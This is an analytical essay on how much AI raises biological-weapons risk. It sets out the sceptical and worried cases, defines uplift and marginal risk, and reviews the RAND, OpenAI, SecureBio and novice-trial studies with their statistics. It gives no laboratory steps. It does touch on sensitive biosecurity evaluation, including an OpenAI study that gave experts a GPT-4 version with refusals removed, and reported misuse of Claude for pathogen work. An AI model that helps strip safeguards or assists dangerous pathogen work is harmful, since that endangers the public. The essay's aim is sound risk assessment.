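# How large is the biological risk from AI? The sceptical case and the replies to it

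## What is being claimed and who disagrees

A biological weapon combines a harmful agent, such as a bacterium, virus or toxin, with a means of spreading it among people, animals or plants. Several states built such weapons in the twentieth century, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans them. Terrorists and cults have also tried to build them, but most failed because it is hard to get hold of a pathogen, grow it, produce enough of it and turn it into a weapon. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gives this explanation in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

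Since 2023 the heads of AI companies, American and British officials and many AI-safety researchers have warned that AI could make a biological attack easier. Many biologists, and some of the scholars who know the old weapons programmes best, reply that the warnings overstate what information can do and understate how hard the laboratory work is. The two sides disagree about how much AI would help, whom it would help, and how soon. Neither claims that AI has already made an attack possible.

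### How AI could raise the risk

Language models, the general AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and offer advice. They gather scattered literature, explain it at the reader's level, suggest experimental steps and help work out why an experiment failed. Sceptics have long argued that a search engine leads to the same facts. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, disagrees. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, he sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a single question and having to hunt for the pieces, probably without success.

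Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from protein or genome data to predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins; before 2020, working out a single one in the laboratory could take months or years. Other tools propose new proteins or whole genomes. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review this work and describe an experiment in which AI-designed genomes yielded 16 viable viruses that infect only bacteria. They also note that no published study has yet shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The tools are also not easy for an outsider to use. A reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of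 the results.

AI agents could remove that awkwardness. An agent is a language model that can plan a job in steps, use other software and act on the results. A user could state a goal in ordinary words and let the agent choose the design tool, give it inputs and interpret its output. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, warns in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* that agents built for the life sciences are also beginning to connect to laboratory equipment and robots. AI developers take the combination of agents and biological tools seriously, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, devoted a paper to it, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The risk from agents is still a forecast, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* concedes that there is no public evidence that an agent has started a weapons project, bought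 the materials for one or made a dangerous organism unsupervised.

Acting on an AI's advice or designs requires physical laboratory work, known as wet-lab work. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist who writes for a general audience, argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that this work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Much of the dispute is about how strong a barrier it is.

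In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 specialists together in Washington, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. They described two separate effects. Language models may let more people attempt something dangerous, and design tools may let people who are already skilled attempt something worse. Many people believe in one effect but not the other.

### The terms of the dispute

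Uplift means how much better someone performs a task with an AI system than with the best alternative, usually the internet. If 10 people in 100 finish a task with the internet alone and 15 in 100 finish it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points, or a 50% increase in successes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of beginners doing biology tasks on computers, also counts a reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a task requires as uplift.

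Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists without it. It does not follow directly from uplift. A chatbot might double the number of people who can write a competent plan and add no risk if none of them can carry it out, while a slight improvement at the step that stops nearly everybody could add a great deal. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, insist on starting from marginal risk. They point out that even non-experts can cause biological harm without AI, so the useful question is what AI changes for a particular actor in a particular scenario.

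A novice is a person without laboratory training in biology. An expert has doctoral-level or equivalent training in a relevant field. Weapons scholars often define "expert" more narrowly. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes, reserves the word for people who combine advanced theory with practical weapons experience. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out her scheme, which classes someone with advanced disciplinary knowledge but no weapons experience as a "sub-expert". These differing definitions cause confusion, because an AI developer who reports that a model outperforms experts and a historian who replies that experts found weapons work very hard may mean different people.

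Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. The sociologist Harry Collins divides it into weak, somatic and communal forms. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as trained use of the hands and eyes, and communal knowledge belongs to a group that works together. A language model might plausibly supply much of the weak form but has no obvious way to supply the other two. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), who are laboratory scientists at SecureBio, say that the idea of such a barrier gives false comfort. They think some misuse would need only foundational laboratory skills, so security policy should not rely on inexperience.

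Known threats are biological agents that already exist or that some programme has already weaponised. Novel threats are agents that someone has newly designed or made more dangerous. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, drew roughly this distinction while answering questions after his annual speech in October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he described one risk from "comparatively low sophistication actors" who gain capability, and "a second and different risk" that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before. Novices are usually associated with known agents and chatbots, and trained scientists with novel agents and design tools. This is a rough guide, and AI agents could blur the distinction.

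### From the warnings of 2023 to the trials of 2026

Public alarm began in 2023. A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that chatbots could give students worrying information about pandemic pathogens within an hour. In July Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the US Congress that people could soon misuse AI to "cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". In the autumn the White House issued an executive order on AI that called for guardrails on engineering dangerous biological materials, and two days later Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of AI-made bioweapons that could endanger millions. Sceptics objected the same year. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts alongside the officials' fears,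 and said that the AI researchers she had read rarely mentioned such arguments.

In early 2024, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and RAND (an American policy research institute) each compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant difference. By August, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), experts from both organisations said that current language models did not increase the risk of a bioweapon, while biosecurity specialists asked governments to regulate a different technology, models that learn from genetic sequences. In December, a team from several universities and AI companies reviewed the literature and found no immediate risk from either kind of model.

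Developers became more worried within months. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts that review with OpenAI's announcement in April 2025 that its models were approaching the level it calls high risk. In May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, citing the model's growing knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear matters. A company can take such precautions without having shown that a model would help an attacker. One participant in the Washington meeting offered a partial explanation for why the companies were worried when the studies were reassuring: research that shaped policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had tested models from 2022.

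New evidence in 2026 supports both sides. Early in the year, the non-profit Active Site published a randomised trial of 153 novices, in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help participants complete a set of laboratory tasks. At about the same time, the study of beginners working on computers found that those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. Chan and colleagues reasonably infer that uplift exists and has so far been greater for digital work than for physical work.

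In September Anthropic disclosed that scientists in countries it did not name had, in five cases, used Claude for work that might have made viruses or toxins more dangerous. It banned the accounts. The cases show that trained people seek this help, but they don't show what the users intended. Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026) reports that Anthropic stressed that such research can serve medicine as well as a military. In his October speech, McCallum said AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons was "not yet realised", but he gave it more weight than any other misuse. In November Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records of the novice trial with a colleague and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. If so, the novices' lack of hand skills was only part of the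 reason they failed.

### Who takes which side

Most of the warnings come from AI-safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, and from the leading AI developers. Their central argument is that people who would like to kill at random seldom have the training to do it with biology, and that this coincidence has protected everyone so far. Amodei fears that AI will end it, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He argues that if enough such people exist, one of them will eventually act. Because the argument does not depend on evidence of a present attack, it is hard to refute or confirm.

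Most of the doubt comes from specialists in weapons and laboratory work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that every stage of a weapon requires different, highly trained people, and that hands-on knowledge matters more in biology than in other fields because living material is so fragile. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security adds that nobody can predict how a pathogen will behave in a human population once it is released. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed practitioners with decades of laboratory experience and came away more reassured than the headlines had led her to expect. Some sceptics also know AI well. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in War on the Rocks by a bioengineer who thinks such sceptics are complacent, names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have experience designing synthetic viruses.

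People who work on public health and biosecurity policy tend to think AI adds to the strain on defences that already have gaps. They want companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders and customers, and they want better disease surveillance, and would even if chatbots did not exist. The Washington participants called such measures "no-regret" because they help against a range of threats. Essays in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists take a similar position, between what one of them calls "the hype and dismissal". CSET's researchers worry that focusing only on AI may draw effort away from the older gaps.

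The size of the biological risk matters particularly to advocates of open-weight models, because officials and companies have repeatedly cited bioweapons as a reason for caution about releasing them. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. In 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn checked the citations in one policy paper that linked language models to bioterrorism and found the evidence unconvincing. Supporters of openness also point to what researchers lose when companies keep models closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) does not play the risk down and looks for a middle path, in which experts map each area of risk separately so that policy stays in proportion.

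Many people fit none of these descriptions. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI. Similarly, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the existing expertise of organisations with laboratories and trained staff, in remarks to the Guardian relayed by Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. This is a serious warning, and in giving it she grants the sceptics' point that expertise still matters.

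In *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one specialist interviewed around 2023 dismisses the fear of chatbots as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". The same specialist calls for urgent federal investment, arguing that design tools will soon defeat the simple checks that companies run on DNA orders. By contrast, Rocco Casagrande, who ran a biosecurity firm, was concerned by the results when his team tested Claude and other models, though Anthropic had hired the firm to do some of that testing.

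Someone who doubts that novices with chatbots pose much biological risk may agree on every fact with someone who fears what state laboratories could do with design tools, and the press may still present them as opponents. Telling real disagreements from apparent ones takes a series of questions, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. Who, with which kind of AI, would do what, and how much more often than before?
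2. Does a chatbot give people more than the internet already gives them?
3. Does its advice help a novice at the laboratory bench?
4. How far can the growth of AI abilities so far stand in for evidence about models that do not exist yet?
5. Why have biological attacks been so rare, and was lack of knowledge the reason?
6. How much of any new danger comes from AI, and how much from cheaper and better biotechnology?
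7. What can outsiders learn from the tests that developers run on their own models?
8. What do those who warn, and those who deny, stand to gain?
9. What is the best case that the evidence so far understates the risk?
10. What would it cost to overestimate the risk?
11. On which points would a change of mind alter somebody's overall conclusion, and what evidence could bring it about?

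## Stating the risk claim so that it can be tested

Almost everyone in this dispute could accept the claim that AI could help people make biological weapons, because it covers everything from a chatbot saving a state laboratory a few hours of reading to a chatbot enabling a teenager to start a pandemic. Sceptics complain that many warnings are so general that no finding could count against them. They have a point about some well-known statements, but several of their own have the same fault.

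### What makes a warning hard to refute

Risk claims are often impossible to test simply because they lack detail. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank wary of early regulation, quotes a 2023 Nuclear Threat Initiative report on new AI capabilities that are "likely to pose some biosecurity risks". That phrase doesn't specify a harm, a date or a size, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would prove it wrong.

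Saying that a risk cannot be ruled out gives almost no idea of how large it is. When Anthropic later explained the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) to develop weapons. This describes the limits of Anthropic's knowledge, and a developer that tests badly can say it more easily because poor tests leave more possibilities open. The words "no longer" do imply that Anthropic had been confident about earlier models. The company called the safeguards precautionary, and being unable to rule out a risk is a reasonable ground for precaution.

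When a study finds no uplift, a common answer is "not yet", meaning that the next model will be different. Models do change, so the answer is fair if it comes with a date that hasn't passed, but it is an evasion if the date is moved each time the prediction fails. In December 2025, Transformer reports, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. The phrase "on the cusp" sets no time limit, so it could be used of models indefinitely.

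The blogger 1a3orn made the harshest version of the complaint in *Propaganda or Science*, calling some of the research "always going to give the same result no matter the state of the world". 1a3orn asks what evidence someone who believes in the risk should expect to see, starting with evidence that language models can supply something people could not easily find elsewhere. The charge goes too far as a description of the whole field, because the 2026 laboratory trial with novices could have supported the warnings or contradicted them, and its result went against them.

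### The five parts of a testable claim

Before anyone can check a claim about AI and biological weapons, its author has to supply five things:

1. **Who is helped:** a novice, an expert, a group or a state.
2. **To do what:** write a plan that specialists judge sound, finish a set of laboratory tasks, or carry out an attack.
3. **Compared with what:** the internet, a textbook, a hired specialist or last year's model.
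4. **By when:** a date or a named model.
5. **By how much:** the change in success rate, time or cost, together with the starting figure.

A warning that AI "doubles the risk" could mean a small or a large increase, depending on the starting figure, which people tend to forget. If 1,000 people attempt something and one would succeed without AI, doubling the success rate adds one success. If 100 would succeed without AI, it adds 100.

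### Amodei's forecast of 2023

The most quoted forecast in this field does better on the five parts than its critics suggest. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, given to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, Amodei (2023) described a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity specialists. He wrote that some steps in causing biological harm required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI systems of the day could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that they would fill in everything still missing "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were not in place. He warned that this could "greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

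The forecast included a date, a capability and an implied comparison with Google and textbooks. But it used "greatly" in place of a number, and "range of actors" could mean hobbyists or trained microbiologists.

During the hearing, a conditional extrapolation about what models could do became something close to a dated prediction. Amodei's spoken remarks, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), kept the two-to-three-year horizon but dropped the "if" clause about guardrails. They also changed the wider range of capable actors to "many more actors" carrying out attacks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, had already opened the hearing by telling the witnesses that a number of them put the most severe biological dangers two years away. Yet The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reports Amodei as saying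 that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon.

The two-to-three-year window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on AI, but Amodei had forecast a capability, so the absence of attacks is weak evidence about whether he was right. His own later assessment is more useful. In January 2026, six months before the window closed, he wrote that language models were approaching the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon "end-to-end", or "may already have reached" it, so he was evidently not sure that his forecast had come true. The novice trial counts against the forecast more directly, at least for untrained people, because it tested models from mid-2025, when the window opened.

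A defender can reply that the leading companies did install guardrails, so the condition was never met. That would help explain why no attack had happened, but it does not work for the capability itself, because testers can examine a model with its safeguards switched off. On the public evidence, Amodei was too early about novices. It is still unclear whether he was too early about people with some scientific training, and his 2023 wording would have let him claim success on fairly slight evidence.

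### Rewriting a sentence from 2026

The January 2026 statement comes from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Its central claim about biology is that models are "likely now approaching the point" where a model without safeguards could help a STEM graduate who had not studied biology "to go through the whole process of producing a bioweapon". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

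| Part | What Amodei supplies | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Someone with a STEM degree but no biology degree | The same, with no laboratory training, working alone or in a stated team |
| To do what | The whole process of producing a weapon | Harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for parts of the process |
| Compared with what | Nothing in this sentence; Google elsewhere in the essay | Similar people with the internet and no AI |
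| By when | "Likely now approaching" | A date, or a named model |
| By how much | "Useful in enabling" | A ratio and a starting rate |

A testable version might be that, by the end of 2026, STEM graduates without biology training who use the best available language model, with its safeguards off, will complete a fixed set of harmless stand-in tasks at least twice as often as similar graduates who have only the internet. The date and tasks are invented for this example. The doubling comes from a nearby passage, where Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He does not list the areas, which matters because the novice trial found no such effect with models from the same period, and both findings could be right if they concern different tasks.

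No ethical experiment can cover the whole process of making a biological weapon, so a testable version of the risk claim can cover only part of it. Someone who believes the risk is large can always reply that the danger lies in the parts left out. This reply is reasonable the first time, provided they also say which untested part would make the difference.

The essay's claim about actual attacks is much harder to test. Amodei says he would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible. He also concedes that the people most able to benefit from AI's help may lack the patience for months of work, or may not want to use disease at all, and calls this the best objection to his view. Still, he sees a serious risk of a major attack "across millions of people and a few years of time". Several years without an attack would be consistent with all of this. To his credit, he warns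 near the start that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

Even a properly stated claim needs evidence before we should believe it. The philosopher David Thorstad is a critic of the effective altruism movement, whose members have done much to raise alarm about catastrophic risks. In *Epistemics* (2023), he argues that an extraordinary claim needs many excellent reasons behind it. It isn't enough that something is physically possible or that present evidence fails to exclude it, so saying that we "cannot rule out" a risk would not meet his standard.

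Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, applies the principle to another philosopher, Toby Ord, who puts the chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30. Ord means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His figure for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000. Thorstad argues that even this lower figure needs a solid argument, because most events have a vanishingly small chance of ending this way, perhaps one in ten billion or far less. He demands especially strong arguments for 1 in 30, because he believes that most experts doubt it. Ord instead asks what will happen when so many people are able to start a pandemic that they include a murderous cult. "But questions are not arguments," Thorstad writes. He also complains that he has had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the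 threat is supposed to be.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why the starting point matters so much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A finding that is 100 times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false is strong evidence by most standards. It would raise the probability of a claim from one in a million to only about one in 10,000, and a sensible person would still disbelieve the claim. If the probability started at one in 100, the same finding would raise it to about one in two.

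The conclusion then depends on the starting figure, which differs enormously from one claim to another. A commenter under *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum post, points out that Thorstad writes mostly about extinction, and that AI could make a very deadly attack easier while the risk of extinction stayed tiny. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. One in roughly forty years gives a starting rate of two or three per cent a year for an attack that kills anyone. The rate for an attack that kills millions must be far lower, and it can't be taken directly from the historical record. The claim that a chatbot makes a beginner better at some laboratory task is not extraordinary, since good tutors do the same. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against high estimates of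 extinction risk but has little force against claims of uplift.

He also relies on what he calls a sceptical expert consensus, but that consensus is less firm than he suggests. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks, reports that biorisk specialists gave a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within a five-year period more than twice the probability that experienced generalist forecasters did. However, only seven of those specialists completed the final survey, so this hardly establishes the opposite consensus.

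### What those who warn say in reply

Defenders of the warnings reply that claims about rare events have to be probabilities, and that a probability can be precise without being easy to refute. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. This forecast specifies an outcome, a comparison and the size of the increase, but not who would cause the epidemic.

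Waiting is not a practical way to test the claim. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is about 86%. If it is 0.3%, the chance is about 97%. A decade without one would barely help us tell which figure is right, and it would take nearly 250 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. One such epidemic would favour the higher figure by only five to one. In the meantime, researchers can check whether AI has the stated abilities. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a virology troubleshooting test that SecureBio introduced in 2025. But it is still the specialists' judgement that a score like this means five times the risk.

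A second reply is that waiting for proof may mean waiting for an attack. One reader of Thorstad's post objected that even if amateur biology were certain to be very dangerous in 2085, there could be no empirical support for that today. Amodei makes a similar point about motive, which "only has to materialize once". But this reasoning would protect any imagined danger from criticism. It persuades only alongside evidence that can be gathered in advance, such as results from trials with harmless tasks. More burdensome measures should also require stronger evidence. Amodei accepts this, writing that far-reaching government action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger than exists today, and he argues for limited rules until more is known.

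Finally, some of the evidence is secret for good reason. In 2023 Amodei described Anthropic's study to senators "at a very coarse level of detail", offered them private briefings, and said that officials who had already heard the findings found them disquieting. The tournament's forecasters gave no written reasons for their figures on catastrophic pathogens, because the reasons might be hazardous. Anthropic itself wrote in a 2026 system card, quoted by Transformer, that restrictions on information left it with "a limited understanding of the threat actors". All this is plausible, but an outsider can't give full weight to findings that only insiders have seen. A developer can usually publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the success rates without revealing any laboratory steps, and a claim made without even those deserves less weight.

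### The sceptics' claims under the same test

Sceptics also make untestable claims. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), specialists in biological disarmament, judged AI "in its current configurations" unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons "in the next few years". This claim is better than most because it includes an outcome and a rough date, and nothing public has contradicted it. But "current configurations" meant the models of September 2024, so a sceptic could attribute any later attack to newer models, much as Amodei's defenders can credit the guardrails. They also wrote that "much, if not all" of what chatbots offer was already online for anyone with above-average search skills. The difference between "much" and "all" matters because a single missing step can stop a project.

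The literature review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is more careful, because it limits its finding of no immediate risk to the language models and design tools available at the time. ITIF was less careful when it called the change in expert opinion by April 2024 an "about-face" and drew a general lesson about premature regulation. A year later, OpenAI's own assessment was moving towards greater risk.

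The strongest sceptical claim, that AI adds nothing, is the easiest to refute, because one sound positive result is enough. The study of beginners working on computers found a large uplift, which refutes the claim in its general form. Sceptics then have to fall back on a narrower claim, for instance that AI adds nothing for novices at the laboratory bench. Amodei accuses sceptics of this kind of retreat, from "it is all on Google" to "it does not help end-to-end". That is unfair to sceptics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley who were already making the point about laboratory skill in 2023.

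A null result is not enough to establish even the narrower claim. In the novice trial, only 5–7% of participants in either group finished the core tasks. If 6% succeed without AI, a trial of 153 people in two equal groups would detect a true doubling about one time in four, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. A testable version of the sceptical claim might be that, until the end of 2028, novices with the best available model will finish a fixed set of bench tasks at most 25% more often than novices with the internet, in trials large enough to detect a difference of that size.

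## Comparing a chatbot with the internet

A common reply to warnings about chatbots is that chatbots only repackage public information. In January 2024 a US advisory commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, concluded that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. Aidan Peppin and colleagues quoted the commission in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and largely agreed.

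Spelled out, the reply is a short argument:

1. Everything dangerous that a language model can tell someone is already public.
2. Anyone able to act on that information could find and understand it about as well without the model.
3. So the model gives nobody meaningful uplift.
4. Without uplift, the model adds no marginal risk.

People who say "it is already online" usually also assume, without saying so, that a chatbot makes public information little easier to find or understand, and their argument depends on this. Statutes and court judgments are public too, yet people still pay lawyers to find the right ones and explain what they mean. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models could be dangerous because they make already public knowledge accessible to more people.

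Only laboratory evidence can show whether hands-on skill is the real obstacle. The repackaging argument is easier to test, because the test needs only people, computers and a control group.

The 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no control group. Three groups of three or four students without scientific training questioned chatbots, but no similar students did the same assignment with a search engine. The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss dangerous subjects, which is consistent with both premises.

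### Two studies from January 2024

In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan. Each team worked on one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023.

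Eight specialists, half of them in biology and half in security, rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula gives lower scores to plans with uneven ratings. A plan rated 3 and 3 scores 3, but one rated 5 and 1 scores about 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

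The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with chatbots 3.30. The p-value for that gap was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to be satisfactory. However, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one point, or more than a quarter of the internet-only average, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

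Mouton and colleagues also read the chat logs to test the claim that everything is public. They found that the most worrying answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet". But one chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, and some users of the other lost time checking its answers. The study therefore measured the safeguards and reliability of 2023 products as well as their knowledge.

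An extra team, skilled with chatbots but with no background in biology or operations, wrote the highest-scoring plan. The team got the biology mainly from reading academic papers carefully, which fits the sceptical case. I would not rely on the ranking, though, because the plan led the next one by only 0.13 points and did not go through the formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two other extra teams, which had a chatbot but knew little about either biology or chatbots, came last and third from last.

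RAND claimed more in its publicity than its data supported. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted the publicity's flat conclusion that language models do not increase the danger of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The report itself was more cautious, saying that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of individuals working alone. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks of roughly 20 to 30 minutes each. The students given GPT-4 used the standard version. The experts given GPT-4 used a special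 version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which removes one of the doubts about RAND's result.

Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. GPT-4 did not save participants time, but it raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, but part of that gain may not be real, because language models write at length and people using a search engine do not always write down every detail they find.

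None of these differences was statistically significant once OpenAI had corrected for the number of comparisons. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce one false positive on average even if there are no real effects, so the threshold has to be stricter when there are more tests. A stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only thing tested. It also argued that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable, but researchers who choose the decisive test after seeing the results can usually find one that is significant. The study suggests a small gain for experts, but it had too few participants to confirm it.

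OpenAI's observations of how participants searched supported the sceptical case more than their scores did. OpenAI had not expected dangerous material to be so easy to find, and described some of it as "already just a quick internet search away". Because bioterrorism has still been rare, it inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be expertise or laboratory access than information.

Peppin and colleagues reviewed both studies that December, together with the classroom exercise and a brief report from Anthropic of "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model. No study that included an internet comparison had reported a clearly significant gain. They also noted that the evidence was narrow, since one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies. Their finding of no immediate risk fairly summarised what anyone had shown by 2024, but they treated the failure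 of small studies to detect a gain as evidence that there was none.

### Stronger results since 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues at SecureBio published in 2025, made the sceptical argument harder to defend. Each question describes a problem with a virology experiment and lists several statements about it. A person or model gets the question right only by picking every true statement and no false ones.

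The expert virologists could use the internet and any other resource except language models and colleagues, and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. They averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, including on questions in their own specialities. If experts score this low with the internet, the answers are not "already online" in a form that would help a beginner with little time.

However, the 94% figure is the share of experts o3 outscored, and it doesn't show by how much or whether o3 was usually right. The test also supplies a list of possible explanations, which a scientist whose experiment failed would not have. Nobody was using o3's answers to carry out a task, so the test measures what a model knows rather than how much it helps a person.

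*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the 2026 study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, tested novices with and without language models. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, some with models and some without. The longest task allowed 13 hours. Participants with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

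Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices with the internet. Random guessing would score about 3%, because a question with five true-or-false statements has 32 possible answers. On a test about working with human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. The novices with models beat the experts on both tests, but the comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30.

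The study has other weaknesses. Ten people are too few to support strong claims about novices in general, some participants already had experience testing or prompting language models, and a few found some of the questions online. These weaknesses don't seem enough to explain a gap that appears on nearly every set of tasks and was already present with developers' models by mid-2025.

### What "4.16 times" means

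The study's headline figure is actually an odds ratio, not a plain ratio of accuracies. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. The odds of a right answer rose about fourfold (an odds ratio of 4.16), but the number of right answers rose only about three and a half times. The gap between these two ratios is small when right answers are rare and grows as they become more common. An improvement from 50% to just under 81% would give the same odds ratio, but the number of right answers would rise by only about 60%.

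The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above 1, which would mean no difference, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. The size of the effect is still uncertain, since the top of the interval is more than twice the bottom.

The low starting figure also matters. Out of 100 such questions, a novice with the internet would get about five right and a novice with models about 17. If a project had five steps, each as hard as one of these questions, and allowed one attempt at each, the novice with the internet would complete it about once in 3.2 million tries and the novice with models about once in 7,000. The novice with models would be roughly 450 times more likely to succeed, but would still nearly always fail. Real steps vary in difficulty and real people try again, so these numbers are not estimates. They do show how readers can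 cite the same study for opposite views, with a worried reader pointing to the relative gain and a relaxed one to the low chance of success.

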